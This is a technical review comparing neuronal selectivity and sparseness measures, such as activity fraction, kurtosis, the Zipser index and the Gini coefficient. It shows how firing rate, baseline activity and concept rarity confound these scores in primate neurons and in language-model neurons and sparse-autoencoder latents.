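# Firing-rate confounds in measuring how selective artificial neurons are

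## Selectivity, sparseness and firing rate in brains and language models

Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to some inputs and not to others. Neuroscientists measure it by presenting many stimuli to an animal or a patient and counting the spikes (brief electrical pulses) that a single cell produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain artificial neural networks by working out what their parts do, use much the same method. They run text through a language model, record the activity of one internal component and check whether it responds to a single concept. The component may be an artificial neuron or something that a second network has learned to extract. The word *unit* covers all of these, including biological neurons.

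Both fields tend to summarize each unit's recording as a single number. That number depends, as intended, on what the unit responds to, but it can also depend on how often the unit is active, how strongly, and how quiet it is the rest of the time. Two units with equally clean preferences can therefore get different scores.

### From spikes to a score

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, recorded 14 neurons in the temporal visual cortex of two macaques, choosing cells that respond mainly to faces. The monkeys watched 68 images, 23 of faces and 45 of woodland, food and other scenes, each for half a second and at least five times. For every image the experimenters averaged the neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, over a 500-millisecond window that opened 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. They took the spontaneous rate from the 200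 milliseconds before it. That leaves 68 numbers per neuron, and a formula then reduces the 68 to one. Theirs is the activity fraction, which equals 1 when a neuron fires equally to every image and falls as fewer images account for the firing. It measures lifetime sparseness, meaning how unevenly one unit's responses spread over many inputs. (Population sparseness is the converse: how unevenly the responses to one input spread over many units.)

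Two of their cells show why the choice of formula matters. One had a baseline rate of 20 spikes per second, which rose by an average of 27 for faces and fell by 3 for other images. The other had a baseline of 3.7, which rose by 9.6 for faces and 1.1 for other images. Subtracting the non-face average from the face average makes the first cell look far more selective, with a difference of 30 spikes per second against 8.5. Dividing the total rate for faces, including the baseline, by the total rate for other images gives about 2.8 for both cells.

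Recordings from people use the same design, but responses are rarer. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes sessions in which epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes see about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks and relatives, six times each. A responsive neuron reacts to between 1 and 3 percent of the pictures on average. One cell in the hippocampus averaged 0.5 spikes per second over a session with 12 pictures, and 45 percent of its spikes fell in the trials that showed Stonehenge. When neurons fire this sparsely, researchers have to decide what counts as a response. Rey and colleagues' criteria included a median of more than one spike in a 400-millisecond window, which they set to exclude neurons with too few spikes, so their test for selectivity includes a minimum firing rate.

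Neuroscientists cared about these numbers because they disagreed over how the brain represents objects. Some proposed grandmother cells, single neurons that each represent a single object. Others proposed a distributed code, in which an object corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name "grandmother cell" to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told MIT students in 1969, about a surgeon who cuts out the cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed similar "gnostic units" at about the same time. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, counts Horace Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers among the defenders of such cells and David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga among the opponents. Data alone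 could hardly settle the dispute, because a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred might also respond to many of the thousands that nobody showed it. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 150 people or objects per neuron, which they regard as an upper bound because a hundred pictures cannot reveal selectivity finer than 1 percent. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found that 314 of 1,415 recorded units responded to exactly one picture, but they note that any silent unit might also have qualified had they shown the right one. Definitions are in dispute too. A commentary on Barwich's paper holds that these human "concept cells" are grandmother cells, whereas Barwich counts them as part of a sparse population code.

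### The same procedure in a network

An artificial neuron doesn't fire spikes but outputs one number for each input, its activation, which researchers can record for far more inputs than a patient could view. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) fed 721,536 photographs to AlexNet, an early image classifier, and recorded about 5,200 of its units. They scored the same units with several existing selectivity measures, and the measures disagreed. Units that looked highly selective on some measures had a low hit rate (they stayed quiet for many images of their favoured category), a high false-alarm rate (they responded to many images outside it), or both. None was nearly as selective as the grandmother-like units that Bowers and others had reported in recurrent networks, so the old dispute about selectivity carried over to artificial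 networks along with the method.

Language models take tokens as inputs, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual complaint about their neurons is that they respond to too many kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. This works when each concept is rare, because few combinations are then in use at once and the network can usually recover which of them produced a given pattern.

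A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a second, separate network that takes the vector x of neuron activations on one token and rewrites it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is a strength that changes from token to token. To get fᵢ, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the neuron activations, adds a bias and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any given token. Each component i is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and the average number of latents active per token is the L0. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with an SAE that turned 512 neurons into 4,096 latents.

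Scoring a latent means recording fᵢ over many tokens and comparing it with a hypothesis about what the latent responds to. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which is convenient to test because software can identify the script from character codes. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active, roughly 620 times what random firing would give. The share rises from 25 percent where the latent is barely active to 98 percent at its strongest activations. These figures measure specificity, which is whether Arabic is present when the latent is active. The latent's sensitivity, which is whether it is active when Arabic is present, is weaker. For example, it does not respond to the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent.

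How selective a neuron appears can depend on how much of its activation range is examined. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem monosemantic when only their strongest examples are inspected. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured something close to this in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, by comparing its neurons with the components of transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate what a layer computes. The neurons scored about as well as the transcoder components on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range. More automatic scores for monosemanticity have appeared since the first SAEs, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three and adds its own.

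### Three quantities in place of one firing rate

A biological neuron's average firing rate mixes together how fast it idles, how many stimuli set it off and how hard it fires when they do. In a network these come apart into three quantities: the baseline b, which is the unit's activity when nothing it prefers is present; the activation frequency f, the fraction of inputs on which it is active; and the size of the response when active, s, counted from the baseline. The mean activation over all inputs is then

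m = b + f × s

and very different units can share the same m. A latent that responds with strength 10 on one token in a thousand has a mean of 0.01. So does one that responds with strength 1 on one token in a hundred, and so does a unit that sits at 0.01 forever and responds to nothing.

For an SAE latent of the kind described above, the baseline is exactly zero and "active" means any value above it. Bricken and colleagues use this definition for a latent's density, another name for activation frequency. "Active" is harder to define for neurons in most current language models. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) traces the habit of ignoring a neuron's negative values to networks with ReLU, which sets them to zero. Smoother functions such as GELU let some of the negative signal through, and the paper finds structure in it. Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply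 two signals together. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that the output of these neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, with opposite effects on the rest of the model.

The activation frequency of such a neuron depends on the threshold chosen for counting it as active. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one per sign, and count only the strongest 50 or so units in a layer as active. Doubling that number would double the average frequency across the layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an earlier study, counts a neuron as active whenever its input signal is above zero, so frequencies from the two papers are not comparable. Units with closely matching weights can also differ in frequency. When Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder component nearly aligned with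 a single neuron, the component was typically active about a third as often as the neuron.

The size of a latent's response depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the latent's strength fᵢ and halving its direction dᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so SAE designers usually fix the length of dᵢ. Within one SAE, though, response size is informative. *From What to How* (2025) examined SAEs trained on CLIP, a family of models that link images with text, and compared three measurements with a score for how coherent each latent's top 20 images are. The average activation over a latent's five strongest images tracked coherence best. The average over all images and the number of images with any activation (which the paper calls the firing rate) also correlated positively with coherence, but less strongly. The first result is partly expected, because the measurement and the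 coherence score are both based on the latent's strongest images. The firing-rate result conflicts with the common belief that rarely active units are the interpretable ones. The GPT-2 study relies on that belief. Its "universal" neurons, which reappear in models trained from different random starts, are seldom active and have heavy-tailed activations, and the paper describes these as properties one would expect of monosemantic neurons.

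### When rate misleads and when it belongs

A confound is a variable that shifts a measurement but is not what one wants to measure. A concept's base rate, the share of tokens that carry it, can be a confound when comparing latents. For example, two latents might each be active on 90 percent of the tokens that carry their concept and on 0.1 percent of all other tokens, with base rates of 1 percent for the first concept and 0.01 percent for the second. Each latent's score is the share of its active tokens that carry its concept. In a million tokens, the first latent has 9,000 hits and 990 false alarms, for a score of 0.90. The second has 90 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, for a score of 0.08. Both latents detect their concepts equally well, and the second scores lower only because its concept is rarer.

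The 0.08 figure is useful to someone who wants an alarm to go off when the rare concept appears. The alarm will run on text where the concept really is that rare, so eleven alarms in twelve will be false. But 0.08 is the wrong figure for judging whether the first latent has the cleaner meaning, or whether one method of training SAEs yields purer latents than another, because the base rate has nothing to do with either question.

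Activation frequency is harder to classify than base rate. With base rate p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate q,

f = p × h + (1 − p) × q

so a unit can be rarely active for three separate reasons. Its false-alarm rate may be low, and then the rarity is selectivity itself. A unit that responds only to Arabic script cannot be active on more than 0.13 percent of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, and a correction that removed every effect of frequency would throw away part of what makes it selective. Its concept may be rare, which is the nuisance in the example above. Or it may miss much of what it is supposed to detect. Halve the hit rate of the first latent and its frequency drops from 1.0 to 0.55 percent, so an index that rewards rare activity would rank the worse detector higher.

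Telling these apart requires measuring the hit rate, and most concepts have no character codes to check against. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then measured the share that also activated it. Across 2,061 latents of a large SAE, this share, called sensitivity, had almost no correlation with activation frequency (−0.06). Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Missed cases therefore do not seem to be the main reason some latents are rarer than others. However, the sample leans towards more common latents because the method needs at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and the rarest latents are the ones whose sensitivity one would most want to know.

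The usual remedy is to compare units with similar firing rates. Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the hippocampus were more likely than unresponsive neurons to fire less during REM sleep, but worried that the unresponsive neurons' lower overall rates might explain the difference. When they repeated the test using 200 unresponsive neurons with baseline rates similar to those of the concept cells, the odds ratio fell only from 4.8 to 4.2. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) groups latents by how often they activate before measuring how well ordinary text embeddings predict their activity, because the accuracy of a trivial guess depends on that frequency.

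Matching can also hide a real difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, compared the most and least stable latents after matching them on activation frequency and found no difference. The matching had pushed both groups into a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, which left little to compare. The researchers then searched the lower frequencies instead.

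## The standard sparseness measures and what they respond to

A sparseness measure reduces one unit's average responses to n inputs, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, to a single number. Most of the formulas use the mean of these responses, m, and their standard deviation, σ, the typical distance of a response from the mean. The formulas differ in how the score changes when every response doubles and when every response rises by the same amount. In a biological neuron, the first change corresponds to firing more strongly overall and the second to a higher baseline firing rate.

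### The formulas and where they come from

The activity fraction that Rolls and Tovee applied to their face cells came from theory. Around 1990 Treves and Rolls were working out how many memories a network of neurons can store, and the answer depended on the quantity

A = m² / (mean of rᵢ²) = m² / (m² + σ²)

A is 1 when all the responses are equal and 1/n when the unit responds to a single input. Doubling every response quadruples the numerator and denominator, so A stays the same. Adding a positive constant raises m but not σ, so A moves towards 1. The value of A depends only on the ratio of σ to m. Rolls and Tovee count it as an advantage that the measure makes no assumption about the mean and variance of the firing rate, but this is true only in the sense that A can be calculated whatever they are.

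A scale on which selective units get low values is awkward to talk about. In 2000 Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned it round:

S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to only one input, and they quote it as a percentage. They recorded 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques watching short movies that imitated what the eye takes in as it moves over a natural scene. S averaged 41 percent when the movie covered only the patch of the visual field that drives a neuron directly, and 62 percent when the movie was four times as wide. Among the frames where the surroundings significantly affected firing, suppression outweighed excitation by about 4.5 to 1. Suppression that halved every response could not explain the rise, because S stays the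 same when all responses shrink by the same proportion, but taking the same number of spikes off every response would have raised S even if the neuron still preferred exactly the same frames.

Theorists of sparse coding have tended to use excess kurtosis:

K = mean of ((rᵢ − m)/σ)⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 makes a normal distribution score 0. The formula uses each response's distance from the mean in units of σ, so scaling all the responses or adding a constant to them doesn't change K. The fourth power gives extreme responses much more weight. A response ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 10,000 times as much as a response one standard deviation away.

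Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone proposed a measure in 2005 based on the entropy of p(r), the probability density of a response of strength r, which one estimates by sorting the responses into bins of width Δr. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, give it as −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r) Δr. Adding a constant to every response shifts the distribution without changing this sum, but doubling every response adds one bit. Taken literally, the formula would give about 3.7 bits for a typical neuron in their recordings, but they report a median of 0.30 and treat higher values as more selective. Their figures fit a slightly different quantity, which is how far the entropy falls short of that of a normal distribution with the same variance. Neither adding a constant nor doubling the responses changes this shortfall. The older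 "breadth of tuning", which Rolls and Tovee cite from Smith and Travers (1979), is a different measure. It is the entropy of each input's share of the unit's total response, so adding a constant changes it.

Two more indices depend on the extremes of the list. The Zipser index, from a 1998 paper by Moody, Zipser and colleagues, is

Z = (n − Σ rᵢ/r_max) / (n − 1)

and, like S, it runs from 0 for equal responses to 1 for a response to one input only. Max-min contrast, (r_max − r_min) / (r_max + r_min), comes from optics, where it describes how strongly a pattern of light and dark bars stands out. *Visual response of ventrolateral prefrontal neurons and their behavior-related modulation* uses a close relative, (r_max − r_min) / r_max, side by side with the Zipser index on neurons tested with twelve images. The pairing is sensible, because the two can disagree completely. A neuron that fired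 at 10 spikes per second to eleven images and stayed silent for the twelfth would score a perfect 1 on the max-min formula and 0.09 on the Zipser index.

Interpretability papers often prefer the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With the responses sorted from smallest to largest, so that r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest,

G = 2 Σ i·r₍ᵢ₎ / (n Σ r₍ᵢ₎) − (n + 1)/n

It is 0 when all responses are equal and approaches 1 when one input accounts for everything.

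| Measure | Multiply all responses by a positive constant | Add a constant to all responses | Value for a unit that is on for a fraction f of inputs and otherwise at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity fraction, A | no change | changes | f |
| Rescaled activity fraction, S | no change | changes | n(1 − f)/(n − 1), close to 1 − f |
| Excess kurtosis, K | no change | no change | 1/(f(1 − f)) − 6 |
| Response entropy, as printed | changes | no change | depends on f and the bin width |
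| Response entropy, as a shortfall from normal | no change | no change | depends on f and the bin width |
| Zipser index, Z | no change | changes | n(1 − f)/(n − 1), close to 1 − f |
| Max-min contrast | no change | changes | 1 |
| Gini coefficient, G | no change | changes | 1 − f |

### A unit that is either on or off

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Suppose a unit responds with strength s on a fraction f of inputs and with 0 on the rest. Its mean response is fs and its mean squared response is fs², so

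A = (fs)² / (fs²) = f

For kurtosis the strength makes no difference, so set s = 1. The mean is then f and the variance f(1 − f). The active inputs lie 1 − f above the mean and the inactive ones f below it, so the average fourth power of the distance is

f(1 − f)⁴ + (1 − f)f⁴ = f(1 − f)·(1 − 3f(1 − f))

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 leaves

K = 1/(f(1 − f)) − 6

This equals −2 for a unit that is on half the time, 5.1 at f = 0.1, 95 at f = 0.01 and 995 at f = 0.001. For rarely active units, reducing the activation frequency tenfold multiplies the kurtosis by about ten.

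Neither result depends on which inputs turn the unit on. Arabic script, the test case from the previous section, made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. An on-off unit that was active on every Arabic token and no other would have an excess kurtosis of 764. So would a unit that switched on for a random 0.13 percent of tokens, or one that responded to thirteen unrelated concepts, each with a base rate of 0.01 percent. Ranking perfect single-concept detectors by kurtosis is the same as ranking their concepts by rarity.

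This also applies to graded responses. Every formula in the table depends only on the collection of response values, so randomly shuffling the responses among the inputs leaves the score unchanged, even though it destroys any relation between the unit and the content of the text. A lifetime sparseness score alone therefore cannot distinguish a unit that tracks a concept from one that doesn't.

When responses are graded, the score also depends on how much their strength varies across the active inputs. A latent that is active on 1 percent of tokens and always responds with the same strength has a kurtosis of 95. If its strengths instead follow an exponential distribution, with many weak activations and a few strong ones, its kurtosis is about 597, the same as that of an on-off unit active on one token in 600. The activity fraction is less sensitive to this variation and only falls from 0.01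 to 0.005.

A unit's activation threshold can produce high kurtosis from noise. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is unrelated to any concept and normally distributed, so its excess kurtosis is 0. If the unit's bias lets only the top tenth of input values through, the output has an excess kurtosis of about 36. If it lets only the top hundredth through, the excess kurtosis is about 450. The unit reads the same direction from the network in all three cases, and only the bias changes.

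Kurtosis is also the same for a unit that is on for 99 percent of inputs as for one that is on for 1 percent, because swapping f and 1 − f leaves the formula unchanged. The activity fraction distinguishes the two units, with values of 0.99 and 0.01. Units that are usually on and respond selectively by turning off may also occur in the brain. In 78 of the 659 monkey neurons for which Lehky and colleagues had a resting rate, images caused large drops in firing more often than large increases.

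These measures also depend on what counts as one input. When Vinje and Gallant averaged each neuron's response over a whole simulated pause of the eye, instead of taking each frame separately, the average S for their widest movies fell from 62 to 45 percent. With text, the size of an input can vary even more, from a single token to a whole document. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand, scattered at random, has a kurtosis of 995 if each token is an input. If each input is a document of 500 tokens, and the latent counts as on when it is active anywhere in the document, it is on for 39 percent of inputs and its kurtosis is −1.8.

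For units that are either on or off, the activity fraction equals the activation frequency. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a study of the human medial temporal lobe, accepts this but argues that the measure can be very misleading when neurons also fire a little to stimuli they are not tuned to. It constructs a class of model neurons in which this off-target firing dominates the score. For example, suppose a unit responds with strength 10 to one input in a thousand and with strength 1 to all the others. Its activity fraction is 0.93, close to the value of 1 for no selectivity, although it is as finely tuned as a unit that responds only to that one input and has an activity fraction of 0.001. Both units have a kurtosis of 995, because adding a constant to every response does not change kurtosis.

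### The 674 monkey neurons

Real neurons fire at graded rates, and the largest direct comparison of these indices shows how much that matters. Lehky and colleagues recorded 674 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, a region involved in object recognition. The monkeys saw each of 806 photographs about ten times, for 105 milliseconds each time. The photographs showed faces, bodies, animals, plants and artefacts on a grey background. The experimenters kept every cell they could record reliably, whatever it responded to. They acknowledge that they would have missed cells that were silent at rest and did not respond to any image shown while the electrode was advancing, but they expected few such cells.

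The median neuron had an excess kurtosis of 1.88, an entropy score of 0.30, a rescaled activity fraction of 0.29 and a Zipser index of 0.77. Max-min contrast was close to its maximum of 1 for every neuron, so it was useless for comparing them. It was this high because r_min is near zero if a neuron hardly fires to even one of the 806 images, whatever its other 805 responses are.

If these neurons were on-off units, the other indices would all give the same figure for how often they are on. Instead, the activity fraction implies that the median neuron is on for 71 percent of the images, the Zipser index implies 23 percent and the kurtosis 15 percent. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers as the share of stimuli a neuron responds to is therefore assuming that its responses are on-off, which is wrong for this part of the brain.

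A smooth, single-humped distribution does much better. Lehky and colleagues fitted seven standard distributions to each neuron's responses, and the gamma distribution fitted slightly better than the rest. Its shape parameter k controls how lopsided the curve is, and its scale parameter θ stretches it. The median fit had k = 3.0 and θ = 2.0. A gamma distribution has a mean of kθ, an excess kurtosis of 6/k and an activity fraction of k/(k + 1). With k = 3, the excess kurtosis is 2.0, the rescaled activity fraction is 0.25 and the Zipser index for 806 images is about 0.74, all near the measured medians. The fit is only rough, since in 91 percent of comparisons the real responses lay further from the fitted curve than random numbers drawn from it did.

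Across the 674 neurons, mean response and kurtosis correlated at −0.52, so neurons that fired less tended to look more selective. This is consistent with the table, which lists kurtosis as unaffected by scale because doubling all of one neuron's responses leaves its kurtosis unchanged. The correlation compares different neurons, whose response distributions also differ in shape, and shape can vary with the mean.

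In a gamma distribution, the scale θ affects the mean but not the kurtosis, while raising the shape k increases the mean and lowers the kurtosis. With θ fixed at 2, raising k from 2 to 4 doubles the mean response from 4 to 8 spikes per second and halves the kurtosis from 3 to 1.5. Lehky and colleagues found almost no correlation between k and θ across neurons (−0.04), so variation in θ does not cancel the effect of k. The size of the resulting correlation between mean and kurtosis depends on how widely the two parameters vary. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, give the settings that Lehky and colleagues used for their simulated neurons, with k and θ drawn independently from separate gamma distributions. Under those settings, the mean and the kurtosis 6/k should correlate at about −0.38. Most of a correlation like the observed one can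 therefore arise without any neuron's score responding to its overall firing level.

Subtracting each neuron's spontaneous rate from its responses left only a weak correlation between mean and kurtosis. The subtraction changes a neuron's mean but not its kurtosis, so much of the original correlation arose because neurons with high resting rates tended to have low kurtosis. A higher baseline alone would not lower kurtosis, but the link may arise because firing rates cannot go below zero. A neuron with a high resting rate can respond by firing either more or less, which makes its response distribution more symmetrical, while the weak responses of a nearly silent neuron cluster at zero and leave only the upper tail.

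Another test in the same paper changed how often the neurons were activated without changing the neurons themselves. Lehky and colleagues randomly chose 100 images from the quarter that had driven a neuron best and counted the responses to them twice. This raised the share of effective images from 25 to about 33 percent. Mean kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47, although the neurons' responses to any given image were unchanged. Repeating 100 images from the least effective quarter raised mean kurtosis slightly, to 3.65. Lehky and colleagues regard these shifts as modest, and they are modest for the paper's purpose, a comparison with the much higher sparseness of whole populations. But a 29 percent drop is a substantial bias for someone comparing two neurons whose preferred stimuli are unequally common in the test set.

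Any single sparseness value is also hard to classify as high or low. Berkes, White and Fiser attribute the inconclusive evidence on whether the visual cortex actively promotes sparse activity to this lack of reference values. They instead compared sparseness across ferrets of different ages and between awake and anaesthetised rats. Lifetime sparseness fell as the ferrets gained visual experience and rose when the rats were anaesthetised. Both results are evidence against the idea that sparse responses mark a well-adapted visual system, and the rat result also shows that a unit's sparseness score can rise when the brain is less active.

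### Sparseness scores in language models

Researchers now apply the same formulas to language models, but often to numbers unrelated to a unit's responses to inputs, so the meaning of a score depends on which numbers were used to compute it.

A neuron's activations over many tokens are the closest parallel to the monkey recordings. In the GPT-2 study discussed earlier, rare activity and heavy tails counted as two signs of monosemanticity, but the on-off formula suggests that they are partly the same observation. A neuron that is rarely on will usually have heavy tails, whatever turns it on, so finding heavy tails as well adds less evidence than it seems to.

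Most of the indices also assume that responses cannot be negative, which holds for spike counts but not for many artificial neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose input signal, measured before the GELU function, has a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1 over a corpus of simple stories. Its highest values, up to 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Its lowest, down to −7.2, fall mostly on "is" and "are". These figures give a Zipser index of 1.5, above its supposed maximum, and a max-min contrast of −3.4. The activity fraction is 0.77, which would suggest a broadly responsive neuron, but adding 2 to every value reduces it to 0 without changing the neuron's preferences.

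Kurtosis can still be used, because it does not depend on where zero lies, but extreme values at either end of the range raise it. The strongest speech verbs lie 5.4 standard deviations above the mean and the strongest forms of "to be" lie 4.7 below it, so a high kurtosis for this neuron would reflect both sets of words. Scoring the neuron after the GELU function would give a different score, since GELU turns a typical input of −2.0 into about −0.05 and so removes most of the lower tail.

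The activity fraction, the Gini coefficient and kurtosis are undefined for a neuron that never activates, because each becomes zero divided by zero. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. An analyst has to leave such neurons out or assign them a value, and in those layers the choice affects most of the neurons.

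Outside language models, researchers have also used the activity fraction in networks built to resemble the brain. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) applies the rescaled version to a network whose units emit spike-like counts, and reports that sparseness increases as the number of units grows from 2 to 2,048. The units produce no negative values, so the formula behaves as it does for neurons. The increase means that the units respond more unevenly, but it doesn't establish whether each one represents something more specific.

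A Gini coefficient can also describe an SAE as a whole. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up how much each latent activates and measures how unequal the totals are across latents. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, a tenth of the latents accounted for about 86 percent of all activation, for a Gini coefficient of 0.903. The paper's own design lowered the coefficient to 0.670. A low value is better here because it means the SAE uses more of its latents. The coefficient does not measure how selective any one latent is. For example, it would be near 0 if every latent were active at random and equally often, with the same strengths.

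*CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to look for neurons that serve one language in a multilingual model. It collects relevance values, which estimate how much a neuron matters to the model's output on a given input, and calculates their kurtosis separately for each neuron and language. A neuron with unusually high kurtosis for French, for example, becomes a candidate French-specific neuron. The on-off result implies that a neuron that matters equally on half of all French inputs has the lowest possible kurtosis, while one that matters on 1 percent of them scores far higher, though the first is surely more important to the model's French. Comparing scores across languages does not remove this problem, because the reference languages' scores come from the same formula. How much it affects the neurons *CRANE* selects is an empirical question. The paper uses its kurtosis threshold only to decide how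 many neurons to intervene on, not to define language specificity.

Another group of methods uses a unit's weights and needs no inputs. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token gives one number per vocabulary token, which measures how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, take the kurtosis of these numbers as a signal of monosemanticity. Their evidence comes from "concept vectors", neurons that earlier work had identified as promoting a single concept and whose removal damages the model's knowledge of it. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

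Since no text passes through the model, a neuron's activation frequency cannot bias this score directly, but the fraction of the vocabulary that the neuron affects can bias it in a similar way. A neuron that promoted 100 tokens out of 100,000 equally and left the rest alone would have a kurtosis of 995, whether the 100 tokens were all names of colours or had nothing in common. A neuron for a concept that covers thousands of words would score lower than a neuron for a single surname, even if each promoted only tokens that belonged to its concept.

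Avrahamy and colleagues ran into meaningless kurtosis with their method, ROTATE, which searches for directions with higher kurtosis and penalizes moving too far from a neuron's weights. The search tended to drift towards "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths, so the researchers had to mask these by hand. They also tried FastICA, an older algorithm that, like ROTATE, looks for high-kurtosis directions one at a time, but it did no better than chance.

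The evidence for ROTATE's directions therefore comes from a separate test. For each direction, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted the direction's description and 40 that did not, and the direction passed if the original neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71 percent of ROTATE's directions passed, compared with 33 to 49 percent of SAE directions and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline. This test does depend on which texts activate the neuron, so shuffling the activations among the texts would ruin the result.

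*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does something similar for SAE latents. It scores each latent's effect on every token in the vocabulary and tests 23 summary measures on an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, including the Gini coefficient and an entropy. Unlike the entropies above, this one first passes the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total so that they add up to 1. The paper treats lower entropy as a sign of clearer meaning. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax entropy, but multiplying them by a constant does. The reverse is true of the Gini coefficient. Suppose one token has a score of 2 and nine others have a score of 0. The Gini coefficient is 0.9 and the softmax entropy is 1.89, out of a possible 2.30. If the scores double, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.9 but the entropy drops to 0.72. Unless the scores are already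 on a common scale, a latent with a stronger effect on the output will appear to have a clearer meaning than a weaker one that favours the same tokens.

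## How resting activity changes a score

Rolls and Tovee calculated the activity fraction of their 14 face-responsive neurons twice from the same spikes. The average over the 68 images was 0.65 with raw firing rates and 0.33 after they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate. If these scores were read as the share of images that drive a neuron, they would mean about two-thirds and one-third. A neuron that fired equally to all 23 faces and was silent for everything else would score 0.34. If a resting rate a little under a third of its response to a face were added to its firing for every image, it would score 0.65.

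### Face cells with and without their resting rate

Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the 0.65 because a neuron passes on its whole firing rate, including resting activity, to the cells it connects to. In models of memory networks, this absolute rate determines how many patterns the network can store and how much those patterns interfere with each other. Rolls and Tovee also report the 0.33 because some neurophysiologists count only changes from the resting rate as a response.

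Subtracting the resting rate also causes a problem when an image pushes a neuron below that rate, because the response is then negative. In the activity fraction, negative responses cancel positive ones in the mean but add to the mean square. A neuron whose rate rose by 5 spikes per second for half the images and fell by 5 for the other half would have an activity fraction of 0, lower than that of a neuron that responds to only one image. Rolls and Tovee set negative responses to zero, reasoning that the neurons they studied mostly respond by firing more. For neurons that often fire less, they suggest measuring from the lowest rate that any image produced. That keeps every response at or above zero, but it makes the whole score depend on one image, and the lowest of 68 averages is bound to be low partly by chance.

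The correction changes scores most for neurons with high resting rates. For non-face images alone, it lowered the score of the cell described earlier with a resting rate of 20 spikes per second from 0.81 to 0.21, and that of the cell with a resting rate of 3.7 from 0.68 to 0.33. Over all 68 images, the score of the cell with the lower resting rate fell from 0.49 to 0.31. The paper reports a fall from 0.58 to 0.49 for the other cell, but the 0.49 cannot be right, because that cell's corrected scores for faces alone (0.55) and other images alone (0.21) allow at most 0.33 for the full set.

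Subtracting the resting rate can also mislead. With raw rates, the 14 neurons looked equally broad among faces (average activity fraction 0.82) and among other images (0.80). After subtraction, the averages fell to 0.60 and 0.35, so the neurons appeared much choosier among woodland and food than among faces. Yet a separate analysis found that a neuron's firing carried 0.39 bits of information about which of 20 faces the monkey was looking at, and only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images. The activity fraction doesn't depend on the overall size of the responses, so once the resting rate is subtracted, a few stray spikes for one woodland scene and none for the next can look like a strong preference.

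### Adding a constant to every response

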